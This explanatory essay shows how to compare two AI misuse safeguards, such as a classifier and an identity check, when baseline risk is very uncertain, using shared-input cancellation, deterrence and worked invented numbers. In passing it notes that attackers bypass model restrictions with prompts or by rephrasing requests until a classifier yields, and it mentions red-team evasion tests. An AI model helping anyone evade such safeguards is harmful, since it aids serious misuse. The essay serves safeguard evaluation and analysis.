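# Shared uncertainties in comparing AI safeguards: when a ranking is firmer than either risk estimate

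## Why one safeguard's effect on risk is so uncertain, and what a comparison can avoid

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder to cause serious harm with an AI system. Some safeguards act on the conversation. For example, a classifier, usually a smaller model running alongside the main one, scans requests and answers and blocks those that would help somebody build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Others act on access, such as an identity check users must pass before the developer unlocks the system's more dangerous abilities. Each safeguard costs money, causes delays or irritates honest users with refusals, so developers have to choose among them, and they would choose better if they knew how much harm each one prevents.

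The harms that matter most here are large, and most have not happened yet. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

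How much of such harm a safeguard prevents depends on two numbers. The baseline risk is the expected harm per year if the developer adds neither of the safeguards it is comparing. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as 100 deaths a year. The fraction removed is the share of the baseline risk that a safeguard prevents, from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the absolute risk reduction, in harm per year. If the fraction removed is 0.3, the same safeguard prevents 30 deaths a year when the baseline risk is 100 deaths a year, and 300 when it is 1,000.

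Baseline risk is different from background risk, which is the expected harm per year if the AI system did not exist. Criminals wrote ransomware long before chatbots could help them, and a safeguard on a chatbot does not stop the attacks they would have carried out without the chatbot.

A comparative judgment is a claim about which of two safeguards removes more risk, or how many times more. For example, someone can believe that safeguard A removes twice as much risk as safeguard B without having an opinion on how many deaths either one prevents. Whether that belief is justified depends on where the uncertainty in the baseline risk comes from.

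### Four numbers multiplied together

Analysts usually build misuse risk as a product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a form common in other risky industries: how often a harmful chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. They then split the first term into the number of people trying and how often each of them tries. In words:

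expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million in losses a year. Now suppose the analyst guessed three of the four numbers too low by a factor of three, and there are really 600 groups making 15 attempts each, with each success costing $3 million. The annual loss is then $540 million, 27 times the first estimate, even though the chance of success is still 2%.

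Errors usually offset each other in part, but the product can still be far off. If the three errors are independent, bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and each 90% likely to stay within a factor of three either way, the product has a 90% range of nearly a factor of seven either way, which makes the top of the range about 45 times the bottom.

The chance of success is the only term that researchers can partly measure by experiment; they cannot count the world's willing attackers that way. Anterola and colleagues point to a test range in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. It does not reproduce real crime, but anyone can rerun it and compare results.

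*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why data on cybercrime are poor, even though the record is richer than for most kinds of misuse. Attackers do not publish their staffing, their costs or the number of campaigns they run. What they do reveal is mostly about their successes, but a risk model needs the failures too. Victims stay quiet to protect their reputations, and they cannot report intrusions they never noticed. The available figures often rest on unstated assumptions, so two sources can give widely different values for the same statistic, and data more than a year old may be out of date.

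Harm per success is also hard to estimate. Ransom payments swing from year to year. Damage per attack is likely to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, so a run of ordinary years is a poor guide to the average. Even for a crime as common as cybercrime, the total damage is poorly known. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues compare that estimate with the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, about a thirtieth as much. The two figures measure different things, since the larger one is global and includes spending on defence, but an analyst who treated the reported losses as the total would be badly wrong.

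The record is even thinner for catastrophic misuse. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that the lack of biological attacks in recent years gives only an upper bound on the risk. Such a bound can be loose. For example, twenty years without an event would rule out, at the usual 95% level, a constant rate above roughly 0.15 events a year, but the true rate could still be 0.1 a year or a thousand times lower. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical risk threshold for biology from the same kind of product, they concluded that the available evidence could not support one.

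### How far the experts disagree

When analysts lack data, they ask experts. The cybercrime study by Murray and colleagues, which the AI risk organisation SaferAI led and published in December 2025, uses nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the best state hacking units. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine, in which a small criminal group holds small and medium-sized firms to ransom.

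The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered a series of hypothetical AI systems, each defined by the hardest task it could solve on one of two standard sets of hacking problems. For each system and each uncertain factor in the model, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert made 50 such judgments. The nine then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

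The experts' estimates of quantities (how many actors, how many attempts, how much harm) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. If that is the whole explanation, the finding is weaker evidence about what experts know than it first seems. The risk estimate is just as uncertain either way, because the quantities are multiplied into it.

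For the other eight models, the researchers prompted instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They checked these simulated experts against human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. As a result, the human estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Agreement with the human experts does not prove accuracy, since nobody knows the true values and the humans may also be wrong.

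Across the nine models, the researchers calculated how much each of the four terms contributed to the uncertainty of the total and found the contributions roughly similar. The chance of success therefore needs work along with the other three terms, and better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results may be useful for relative and directional analysis, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. They also leave safeguards out of their models. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can still use prompts to bypass the restrictions on even leading models. All of this uncertainty is therefore about the baseline risk, and doesn't include uncertainty about what fraction of that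 risk a safeguard removes.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They combined their own estimates with those of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) in a pilot survey with 17 to 21 respondents per wave. In each of the three groups, the top of the 90% interval for expected damage was ten to a hundred times the bottom. The respondents disagreed most about how willing states would be to launch such a worm and how capable middling attackers are, both questions about the number of actors.

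One pair of results from that survey is more encouraging, because experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the level of a risk than about how much AI progress would multiply it. Halstead and Righetti asked for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, first with no further progress in AI, and then supposing that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need. In the second case the median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%, almost a threefold difference. But these were 3.5 times and 3 times their respective answers in the first case. Two medians from a small pilot survey are weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if people disagree about how dangerous the world is and roughly agree about what a given change does to it.

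The pattern did not extend to safeguards. The survey also asked about keeping the model proprietary with safeguards, and about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing it openly. The median respondent in both groups expected each policy to reduce risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much and reached no consensus on which policy was best, so even a comparative question can lack a firm answer.

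### Two cars and one exchange rate

An example from life-cycle assessment, the field that compares the environmental impacts of products, helps explain when a comparison can be firmer than the estimates behind it. A buyer in Europe is choosing between two cars priced in dollars. The first costs $45,000 and the second $50,000, each give or take $2,000. The first car is cheaper even if its price is at the top of its range, $47,000, and the second's is at the bottom, $48,000.

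But the buyer pays in euros and is unsure of the exchange rate: 100 dollars might be worth anything from 80 to 120 euros. Converting each price separately, with both sources of error included, gives about €45,000 for the first car (range 34,000 to 56,000) and €50,000 for the second (38,000 to 62,000). The ranges overlap so much that a careless reader would report no clear difference in price.

That conclusion is wrong because the same exchange rate, whatever it turns out to be, will apply to both cars. At 80 euros per 100 dollars, the central prices are €36,000 and €40,000. At 120, they are €54,000 and €60,000. A change in the rate moves both prices together and never changes their order. It does change the saving, which is €4,000 at the lower rate and €6,000 at the higher one, so a buyer who wants to know the saving in euros still needs the rate.

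The exchange rate is a shared input, an uncertain quantity that has the same true value whichever car the buyer chooses. The two dollar prices are separate inputs, because each applies to only one car and one can turn out high while the other turns out low. The overlap in euros was misleading because it came almost entirely from the shared input. If each dollar price had been uncertain by $4,000, the ranges would have overlapped in dollars too, and knowing the exchange rate would not have settled which car was cheaper.

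A developer may have two candidate safeguards, A and B, for the same AI system. The number of attackers, their attempts and the harm they do seem much like the exchange rate, because they are very uncertain but exist whichever safeguard the developer picks. The fractions that the safeguards remove seem like the dollar prices. If the resemblance holds, an analyst who cannot say within a factor of ten how much harm either safeguard prevents may still be able to say which prevents more.

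A comparison does not always avoid these uncertainties. An identity check might deter some attackers from trying at all, so the number of attempts would differ between the two safeguards. Respondents to the worm survey expected deployment safeguards to stop mainly low-skilled attackers and more sophisticated ones to get around them. If A stops amateurs and B stops professionals, their ranking depends on how much of the harm comes from each group, which nobody knows. The fractions removed by A and B may also be so uncertain that their ranges overlap even before the baseline risk is considered.

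## Write both safeguards into one risk model

To compare safeguards A and B, an analyst has to put both into the same model. One figure for the number of attacks then feeds both results, and the analyst can work out algebraically how it affects the comparison. Two separate risk reports, even from the same team, would each give a range for one safeguard's effect, perhaps $1 million to $3 billion a year, but a reader could not tell how much of the uncertainty in the two ranges comes from the same source.

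Murray and colleagues draw their risk models as networks in which each uncertain quantity is a node with arrows to whatever depends on it. When several events have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, their methodology allows those events to share a parent node. Two safeguards can be modeled the same way, with the number of attempts as a single node that has arrows to both A's result and B's.

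### The model

Multiplying the number of actors by the attempts each one makes gives the total number of attempts, so the four-term product for misuse risk shortens to three terms:

R = N × p × H

R is the baseline risk, N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm per success. All three describe a world in which the developer has added neither safeguard. Write eA and eB for the fractions of R that the two safeguards remove. The absolute risk reductions are then:

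reduction from A = R × eA

reduction from B = R × eB

The fraction removed can combine several effects. Suppose an identity check deters a fifth of all attempts and halves the success rate of the rest. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the baseline risk remains, so the fraction removed is 0.6. A classifier that deters nobody and blocks 60% of attacks has the same fraction removed. The two safeguards are equivalent in the model, though the fraction is harder to estimate when part of it is deterrence, which a laboratory test cannot measure.

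Murray and colleagues describe how a safeguard could be added to their cybercrime models by multiplying by one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous abilities. If a safeguard cuts that probability from 1 to 0.4, and harm falls in proportion, the fraction of harm removed is 0.6. The factor should multiply only the harm that depends on the AI system, not the background risk.

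### What drops out and what stays

Dividing one reduction by the other gives

(R × eA) / (R × eB) = eA / eB

The baseline risk cancels out of the ratio, along with the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. If A removes 60% of the risk and B removes 45%, A removes 1.33 times as much as B, whether the baseline risk is a million dollars a year or a trillion.

Subtracting one from the other gives

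(R × eA) − (R × eB) = R × (eA − eB)

The difference still depends on R, but because R is positive, the sign depends only on the effectiveness terms: it is positive when eA is larger than eB and negative when eA is smaller. An analyst can therefore ignore R when working out which safeguard removes more risk, but needs it to work out how much more. The gap is $150,000 a year if the baseline risk is $1 million, and $150 billion if it is $1 trillion.

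A shared input cancels when it drops out of a ratio, a difference or the sign of a difference. Logarithms make this easy to see because they turn a product into a sum. The logarithm of A's reduction is ln N + ln p + ln H + ln eA, and B's is the same except that ln eB replaces ln eA. Subtracting one from the other leaves only ln eA − ln eB. Murray and colleagues use the same property in their cybercrime study to divide the rise in risk caused by AI among the factors of their model. Since the factors multiply, each one contributes the logarithm of its own increase to the logarithm of the total, regardless of the levels of the other factors.

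A shared quantity cancels differently when it is added instead of multiplied. The main example is background risk, G. Total harm is G + R × (1 − eA) if the developer chooses A, and G + R × (1 − eB) if it chooses B. Subtracting the first total from the second removes G and leaves the same gap as before, R × (eA − eB). If we divide one total by the other, neither G nor R cancels.

With a baseline risk of $100 million a year and no background risk, A leaves $40 million of harm and B leaves $55 million, so A leaves 27% less. Adding a background risk of $500 million raises the totals to $540 million and $555 million, so A leaves only about 3% less. The gap is $15 million in both cases, yet the choice can be made to look important or trivial by quoting one percentage or the other. Both percentages are correct, but the second depends on the background risk, which is also poorly known. The ratio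 of the two reductions avoids this problem because background risk does not affect either reduction.

### Safeguards A and B in numbers

The following figures are invented, but the uncertainty in them is of the kind that experts report for catastrophic misuse.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Shared or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1 to 100 | Shared |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | Shared |
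| Harm per success | $1 billion | $100 million to $10 billion | Shared |
| Fraction removed by A | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.72 | Separate |
| Fraction removed by B | 0.45 | 0.375 to 0.54 | Separate |

Each shared input is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, and each fraction by a factor of 1.2. All five are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve, so a value ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of it. Lognormal curves have no upper limit, so the model includes a probability of about 1 in 2,000 that the chance of success exceeds 100%, which is impossible. This hardly affects the ranking, because the chance of success cancels when the two risks are compared.

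The median baseline risk is 10 × 1% × $1 billion, or $100 million a year. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the combined uncertainty is smaller than a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 either way. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which gives a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. The 90% interval for the baseline risk therefore runs from about $1.9 million to $5.4 billion a year.

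The median reductions are $60 million a year for A and $45 million for B. Each is again uncertain by a factor of about 54, because an extra factor of 1.2 adds almost nothing to an uncertainty that large. A's reduction could be from $1.1 million to $3.3 billion and B's from $0.8 million to $2.4 billion, so the two ranges overlap even more than the car prices did in euros.

Now hold the fractions at their medians and move the baseline risk from one end of its interval to the other:

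| Baseline risk per year | Reduction from A | Reduction from B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 million | $1.1 million | $0.8 million | $0.3 million | 1.33 |
| $100 million | $60 million | $45 million | $15 million | 1.33 |
| $5.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 1.33 |

The ratio is the same in every row, and its only uncertainty comes from the two fractions. Two independent factors of 1.2 combine to 1.2^√2, or 1.29, so the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.33 / 1.29 to 1.33 × 1.29, or 1.03 to 1.73. At that level, A prevents between 3% and 73% more harm than B.

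None of this makes the size of the gap more certain. The gap is about $15 million a year, uncertain by a factor of more than 50 either way, and the uncertainty in the fractions widens that range slightly. The $15 million figure uses the middle value of every input. Averaging the gap over all the values the inputs might have gives roughly $280 million, because a few possible worlds with a very high baseline risk pull the mean far above the median. So if A costs $50 million a year more than B, knowing that A removes more risk does not show that the extra money is well spent.

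### The probability that A removes more

When both reductions are lognormal, the probability that A's is larger has an exact formula:

P(A removes more than B) = Φ( ln(mA / mB) / √(sA² + sB² − 2ρ·sA·sB) )

The symbols mean the following:

- mA and mB are the medians of the two reductions.
- ln is the natural logarithm, so ln(mA / mB) is A's lead on the logarithmic scale. It is zero if the medians are equal.
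- sA and sB are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the two reductions, a measure of how uncertain each one is. If a 90% interval extends by a factor of k either way, s = ln(k) / 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.
- ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 if they are independent.
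- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.645) is 95%.

The expression under the root is the variance of the difference between the two logarithms, and its last term subtracts the uncertainty that the two reductions share. The formula therefore compares A's lead with the uncertainty about that lead.

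Since R cancels, it is quickest to apply the formula to the fractions alone. The medians are 0.60 and 0.45, so the lead is ln(1.33) = 0.288. Each fraction has s = ln(1.2) / 1.645 = 0.111, and the two are independent, so ρ is 0. The root is 0.157, the lead is 1.84 times as large, and Φ(1.84) is 97%. The intervals for the two fractions overlap between 0.50 and 0.54, but B rarely comes out ahead because A must be near the bottom of its range while B is near the top of its own.

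The same formula works on the full reductions of $60 million and $45 million. The lead is still 0.288, but each reduction now has s = 2.43, about 22 times as large as before. The two share almost all of that uncertainty, so their correlation is 0.998. With these numbers, the formula again gives 97%.

If the analyst instead treats the two totals as independent and sets ρ to 0, the root grows to 3.43 and the probability that A removes more falls to 53%, even though nothing about the safeguards has changed. This assumption in effect allows A to face 100 attempts a year while B faces one, although whichever safeguard the developer chooses will face the same attackers.

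Guessing the correlation roughly does not fix the mistake. The formula gives 60% with ρ at 0.9, which most people would call very strong, and 80% with ρ at 0.99. When the shared uncertainty is this large, tiny errors in ρ change the result a lot, and no expert can tell 0.99 from 0.998 by intuition. Writing the shared inputs into the model and letting them cancel is much safer.

Shared uncertainty can also remain in a ratio if the division is done carelessly or for a different purpose. In their cybercrime study, Murray and colleagues chart the factor by which AI multiplies the total risk. The height of each bar is the average risk with AI divided by the average risk without it. The error bars, however, divide a range of values for the risk with AI by the fixed average risk without it, so they still include any uncertainty common to the two totals. As the researchers intend, the error bars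 show the uncertainty in the risk with AI, not in the factor itself.

If two options share few inputs, a low probability may be correct. *Accommodating uncertainty in comparative risk* examines the New Jersey Comparative Risk Project, which compared different risks. The paper concludes that simulation could produce rankings, but they were too imprecise to be useful, while a sorting technique helped despite the uncertainty. The rankings may have been imprecise because different hazards have different causes and victims, so little of the uncertainty cancels. Comparing two safeguards against the same misuse is a much more favourable case.

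Even in that case, the 97% depends on each fraction being uncertain by only a factor of 1.2. If the factor were 1.5, A's fraction would range from 0.40 to 0.90 and B's from 0.30 to 0.68, and the probability that A removes more would fall to 80%. Cancellation removes the uncertainty about attackers and harm, but not the uncertainty about how well either safeguard works.

Psychologists and philosophers have a separate reason for preferring comparisons. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that comparative judgments can be more stable or reliable than absolute ones, and that some researchers want to replace absolute judgments with comparative ones to reduce noise. This reason concerns how people judge, so it could apply even to two options with no inputs in common. Cancellation is a property of the model and would hold even if each number came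 from a different expert who had never thought about the comparison. The two reasons can support each other, but people can also agree consistently on a wrong ranking, so it is still necessary to check what cancels.

### Order, ratio and size

All the results so far have been in dollars per year, but analysts often want another output. The methodology of Murray and colleagues, for example, is meant to yield the probability of at least one successful incident in a year as well as the expected impact. Switching from expected impact to this probability doesn't change the order of two safeguards, but it may change the ratio of their reductions.

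Let λ be the number of catastrophes expected per year with neither safeguard. With A in place the expected number is λ × (1 − eA). If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of having none in a year is exp(−λ(1 − eA)), where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − exp(−λ(1 − eA))

and the same expression with eB applies to B. In the running example λ is attempts times success probability, 10 × 1%, or 0.1 a year. The table compares that case with two much more dangerous worlds, with the fractions at their medians.

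| Expected catastrophes per year (λ) | Yearly chance with neither safeguard | Reduction from A, percentage points | Reduction from B, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 63% | 30 | 21 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

A is ahead in every row, but the ratio of its risk reduction to B's grows from 1.34 to about 4.5 as catastrophes become more frequent. When catastrophes are rare, the chance of at least one is almost the same as the expected number, so the ratio stays close to 1.33. At ten a year, a catastrophe is nearly certain with or without either safeguard. A lowers the chance to 98.2% and B lowers it to 99.6%, so both reductions are tiny, but A's is about 4.5 times as large. Both ratios are valid. The 1.33 ratio compares how much each safeguard reduces expected harm, and the 4.5 ratio compares how much each raises the chance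 of a year without a catastrophe. A claim that A is "four times as good" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the number measures.

The ratio also depends on the baseline again, so a reader needs λ to know which row applies. In the running example the effect is limited, because the ratio only moves from 1.33 to 1.7 as λ goes from about 0.004 to 2.6, its 90% interval, and the chance that λ is 10 or more is about 1%. With a higher median rate, the problem would be serious.

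More generally, if A leaves less harm than B, A also scores lower on any scale that always rises with harm, provided the analyst uses the same scale for both. Such scales include the chance of at least one catastrophe, the logarithm of harm, and a scale that counts a death in a large disaster as worse than a death in a small one. An analyst can therefore rank the safeguards without knowing which of these scales is right.

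The transformation leaves the winner unchanged in each possible state of the world, so A still wins in 97% of them. But the safeguards' averages can change order. If A usually removes a little more risk but occasionally fails badly, a scale that weighs large disasters heavily could give B the better average even though A wins in most worlds.

A pass mark is a borderline case because the result changes only at the threshold, not steadily with harm. Suppose a regulator tolerates up to $50 million of remaining harm a year. If the baseline risk is $100 million, A passes with $40 million left and B fails with $55 million. Both fail if the baseline risk is $1 billion, and both pass if it is $10 million. The pass mark can therefore give A and B the same result, but it can never rank B above A. We need to know the baseline risk to tell whether the results are the same.

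### Two conditions for cancellation

Everything above assumed that R was the same quantity in both reductions and multiplied both fractions. An input cancels completely only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has the same true value whichever safeguard the developer chooses.
2. It acts on both results in the same way.

Each condition can fail in the example of the two cars priced in dollars. If the buyer would pay for one car today and the other in six months, two exchange rates apply, and they may differ. If one car is priced in euros, only one exchange rate applies, but it affects only one of the prices. In both cases, uncertainty about exchange rates makes it uncertain which car is cheaper.

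The meaning of "the same way" depends on whether the analyst wants a ratio, a difference or a ranking. An input cancels from the ratio of two risks only if it multiplies both, and from their difference only if it adds the same amount to both. It doesn't change their ranking as long as it enters both through the same increasing function. An input can therefore affect the ratio without affecting the ranking, as λ does for the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

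For safeguards, a deterrent effect breaks the condition of equal value. Suppose an identity check lowers the number of attempts from N to NA and blocks a share bA of the attacks that remain, while a classifier leaves N unchanged and blocks a share bB. Dividing the risk that remains under the identity check by the risk that remains under the classifier gives

(NA / N) × (1 − bA) / (1 − bB)

The chance of success and the harm still cancel. The number of attempts now enters only as the share that survive the check, which may be much easier to bound than the number itself. Even if nobody knows whether there are one or 100 attempts a year, it could be reasonable to believe that between half and nearly all of the people behind them would carry on.

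Murray and colleagues point out that more people could be expected to try an attack when its chance of success is higher, though their models leave this link out. Any safeguard that makes attacks fail may therefore also deter them, even without an identity check. If A blocks more attacks than B and attackers notice, the number of attempts will fall further under A, and the simple model will understate A's lead. Other differences in the inputs could favour B, so an analyst has to check that each input has the same value for both safeguards.

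Attackers' skill can break the other condition. When the developer chooses a safeguard, the people who want to misuse the system may be equally skilled whichever one it picks. But a skilled attacker might rephrase requests until a classifier lets them through and still have no way past an identity check, or the reverse. Skill then changes eA and eB, the fractions removed, by different amounts. This can reverse the ranking even though every term in R cancels, and the algebra doesn't show it because skill is not written as a separate term.

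## Check that each input has the same value for both safeguards

The first condition for cancellation is that an input has the same true value under both safeguards. One way to check this is to imagine two copies of the world that are identical until the day of the decision, when the developer adopts A in one and B in the other. If the input could then take different values in the two copies, it is two separate inputs, and the model needs a symbol for each.

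An input can have the same value for both safeguards even if that value is uncertain. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse an AI system next year, but if neither safeguard affects their decision to try, the number is the same for both. Entering the same estimate for both safeguards, such as "10 attempts a year", does not make the true numbers equal.

The table applies the test to two safeguards against the same misuse of the same AI system, both starting on the same day.

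| Input | Could it be high under one safeguard and low under the other? | Shared or separate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Yes, if attackers know about one safeguard and give up or go elsewhere because of it | Shared only if both safeguards deter equally, or not at all |
| Attempts per attacker | Yes, if one safeguard bans users after a failed attempt and the other lets them try again | Shared only if retrying is equally easy |
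| Harm per success | No, if the same attackers would hit the same targets | Shared |
| Access to other AI models | No, because other developers decide what to release | Shared, though the number of people who switch may differ |
| Law-enforcement response | Yes, if only one safeguard gives the police a name to pursue | Police budgets are shared, but the chance of an arrest is separate |
| Fraction removed | Yes, because one safeguard can have a flaw that the other lacks | Separate |
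| Upkeep | Yes, because one safeguard may need constant retraining to keep working | Separate |
| Cost | Yes | Separate, apart from common prices such as engineers' wages |

These answers hold only for this kind of pair. They change if the two safeguards protect against different kinds of attack or start in different years. Even for this kind of pair, the answers in the first two rows depend on how attackers react.

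### Attackers who react to a safeguard

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it aims to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing". Difficulty lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If access is unappealing, fewer people try, so the number of attempts depends on the safeguard.

Terrorism researchers have studied this problem for decades. In *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, John, Dillon and colleagues (2022) use made-up numbers to work through a decision to put sniffer dogs at an airport checkpoint. Without dogs, the yearly chance of an attempt is 5% for bombings and 5% for gun attacks, guards intercept 70% of either, and the expected loss is $44.3 million a year. With dogs, the chances fall to 1% for bombings and 4% for gun attacks, guards intercept 90% of bombs and 80% of guns, and the expected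 loss falls by $35.7 million a year, to $8.6 million.

An analyst who treated attempts as a shared input would leave both attack probabilities at 5% and change only the interception rates, so the dogs would seem to prevent $25.5 million. If a hidden scanner prevented $30 million through better interception alone, the analyst would rank it above the dogs, even though the dogs actually prevent more than that.

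Adding a separate estimate of deterrence would not fix this, because it would count some attacks twice. Guards would have intercepted some of the attacks that the dogs deterred. If only the attack probabilities change, the dogs prevent $28.2 million in losses. Adding the $25.5 million from better interception alone gives $53.7 million, far more than the true total of $35.7 million. The correct method is to multiply the shares of risk that remain after each effect, separately for each type of attack. The dogs cut bomb attempts to a fifth and the share of bombs that get past the guards to a third, so a fifteenth of the $32.3 million expected loss from bombs remains, or $2.2 million. For guns, the shares are four-fifths and two-thirds, which leaves $6.4 million of $12.0 million. The total remaining loss is therefore $8.6 million.

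In the running example, suppose A is a hidden classifier that deters nobody, B is an identity check, and the 0.45 for B comes from a red-team test. In such a test, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes it, contractors, employees or outside users have the job of evading the safeguards. Nobody in the test stays away, so the result leaves out deterrence. If B also deters a share d of real attempts, it leaves

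(1 − d) × 0.55

of the baseline risk, while A leaves 0.40. The two are equal when d is 0.27. This is a break-even value, meaning the value of an input at which the order of two options reverses. If B deters more than 27% of attempts, it removes more risk than A.

Deterrence can be that large, at least for car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that helps the police find the car if it is stolen. In Mexico, Ford fitted it to certain models in four states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to estimate that the theft risk of those cars fell by 48% (*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*). *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* explains that fitting Lojack in the United States did not make an individual car less likely to be stolen, because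 thieves could not tell which cars had it. Any fall in theft there therefore benefited owners with and without it. People who want to build weapons may be much harder to discourage than car thieves, so the 48% is not an estimate for AI misuse.

Some deterred attackers go elsewhere. In Mexico, thieves stole about 119 fewer Lojack-protected cars a year but about 22 more cars of the same models in states without Lojack, so 18% of the reduction moved across state lines. The evidence on terrorism is mixed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) also studied metal detectors and found that some attacks moved elsewhere, while some that the detectors were not aimed at fell.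 *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no evidence that stronger security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad.

Attackers stopped by one AI model's safeguards may switch to another model. Murray and colleagues note that attackers can use a modified open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, instead of getting around a closed model's safeguards. This displacement affects the ranking only if people deterred by B switch more readily than people blocked by A or B. If everyone switches at the same rate, both safeguards lose the same proportion of their benefit and the break-even value stays at 27%. If blocked attackers give up but 18% of deterred attempts move to an unguarded model that is just as useful, B has to deter 41% of attempts to match A. If more than 40% of deterred attempts move,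 B cannot match A even by deterring every attempt.

A visible safeguard might increase the number of attempts instead of reducing it. In an experiment reported in *Security Theatrics*, members of the public played attackers choosing between airport scenes. Dogs with handlers deterred them, but biometric scanners attracted them. Real attackers may choose differently, but if visible safeguards can change the number of attempts in opposite directions, we can't assume that two safeguards would face the same number just because both are visible.

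A stronger safeguard may not deter more people either. In the model of *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker's best level of effort first rises as the defender spends more, then falls, and finally reaches zero. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has a formula with the same shape. An attacker and a defender race to find a flaw in a system, and the attacker's best effort is

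a = (1/r) × [√(v·r·m / (c·μ)) − m], or zero if this is negative

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs them, v is the value of a successful attack to the attacker, r is the productivity of the attacker's search and c is its cost. The attacker gives up once m × μ reaches v × r / c. With the repair rate held fixed, the formula implies that effort peaks when the defender finds flaws at a quarter of the rate needed to deter the attacker completely. Below that point the attacker can win cheaply, so a faster defender makes it work harder. The chance of a successful attack never rises as the defender gets faster, however. In this model the attacker's effort fails the same-value test, but a defender that is faster at both finding and repairing flaws is still at least as safe.

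### Different routes to harm

Suppose A blocks help with biological weapons and B blocks help with hacking. There could be many capable hackers and almost no capable bioweapon makers, or the reverse, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all separate inputs. The ratio of the two reductions is now

(Rbio × eA) / (Rcyber × eB)

and nothing in the baseline risks cancels. If each baseline has the median and range of the running example, and the two are independent, the probability that A removes more risk is 53%. That is the figure the formula gave earlier when an analyst wrongly treated the two totals as independent, but here it is correct.

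Two routes can also share some inputs and not others. Of the nine risk models in Murray and colleagues' cybercrime study, amateur phishing and state espionage have different attackers, targets and methods. But two of the ransomware models describe the same type of criminal group using the same method, one against small firms and the other against large ones. If safeguard A protects small firms and safeguard B protects large ones, the number of groups may be the same for both, while the harm per successful attack differs. The numbers of attempts may move in opposite directions, because a group that devotes more time to large firms has less time for small ones.

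### Different starting dates

Two safeguards that start in different years, such as 2027 and 2029, face different baseline risks even if they guard against the same attack, because baseline risk depends on how capable AI is. In the models of Murray and colleagues, total risk is significantly higher if AI can solve all the hacking problems they use than at the level AI had reached in late 2025.

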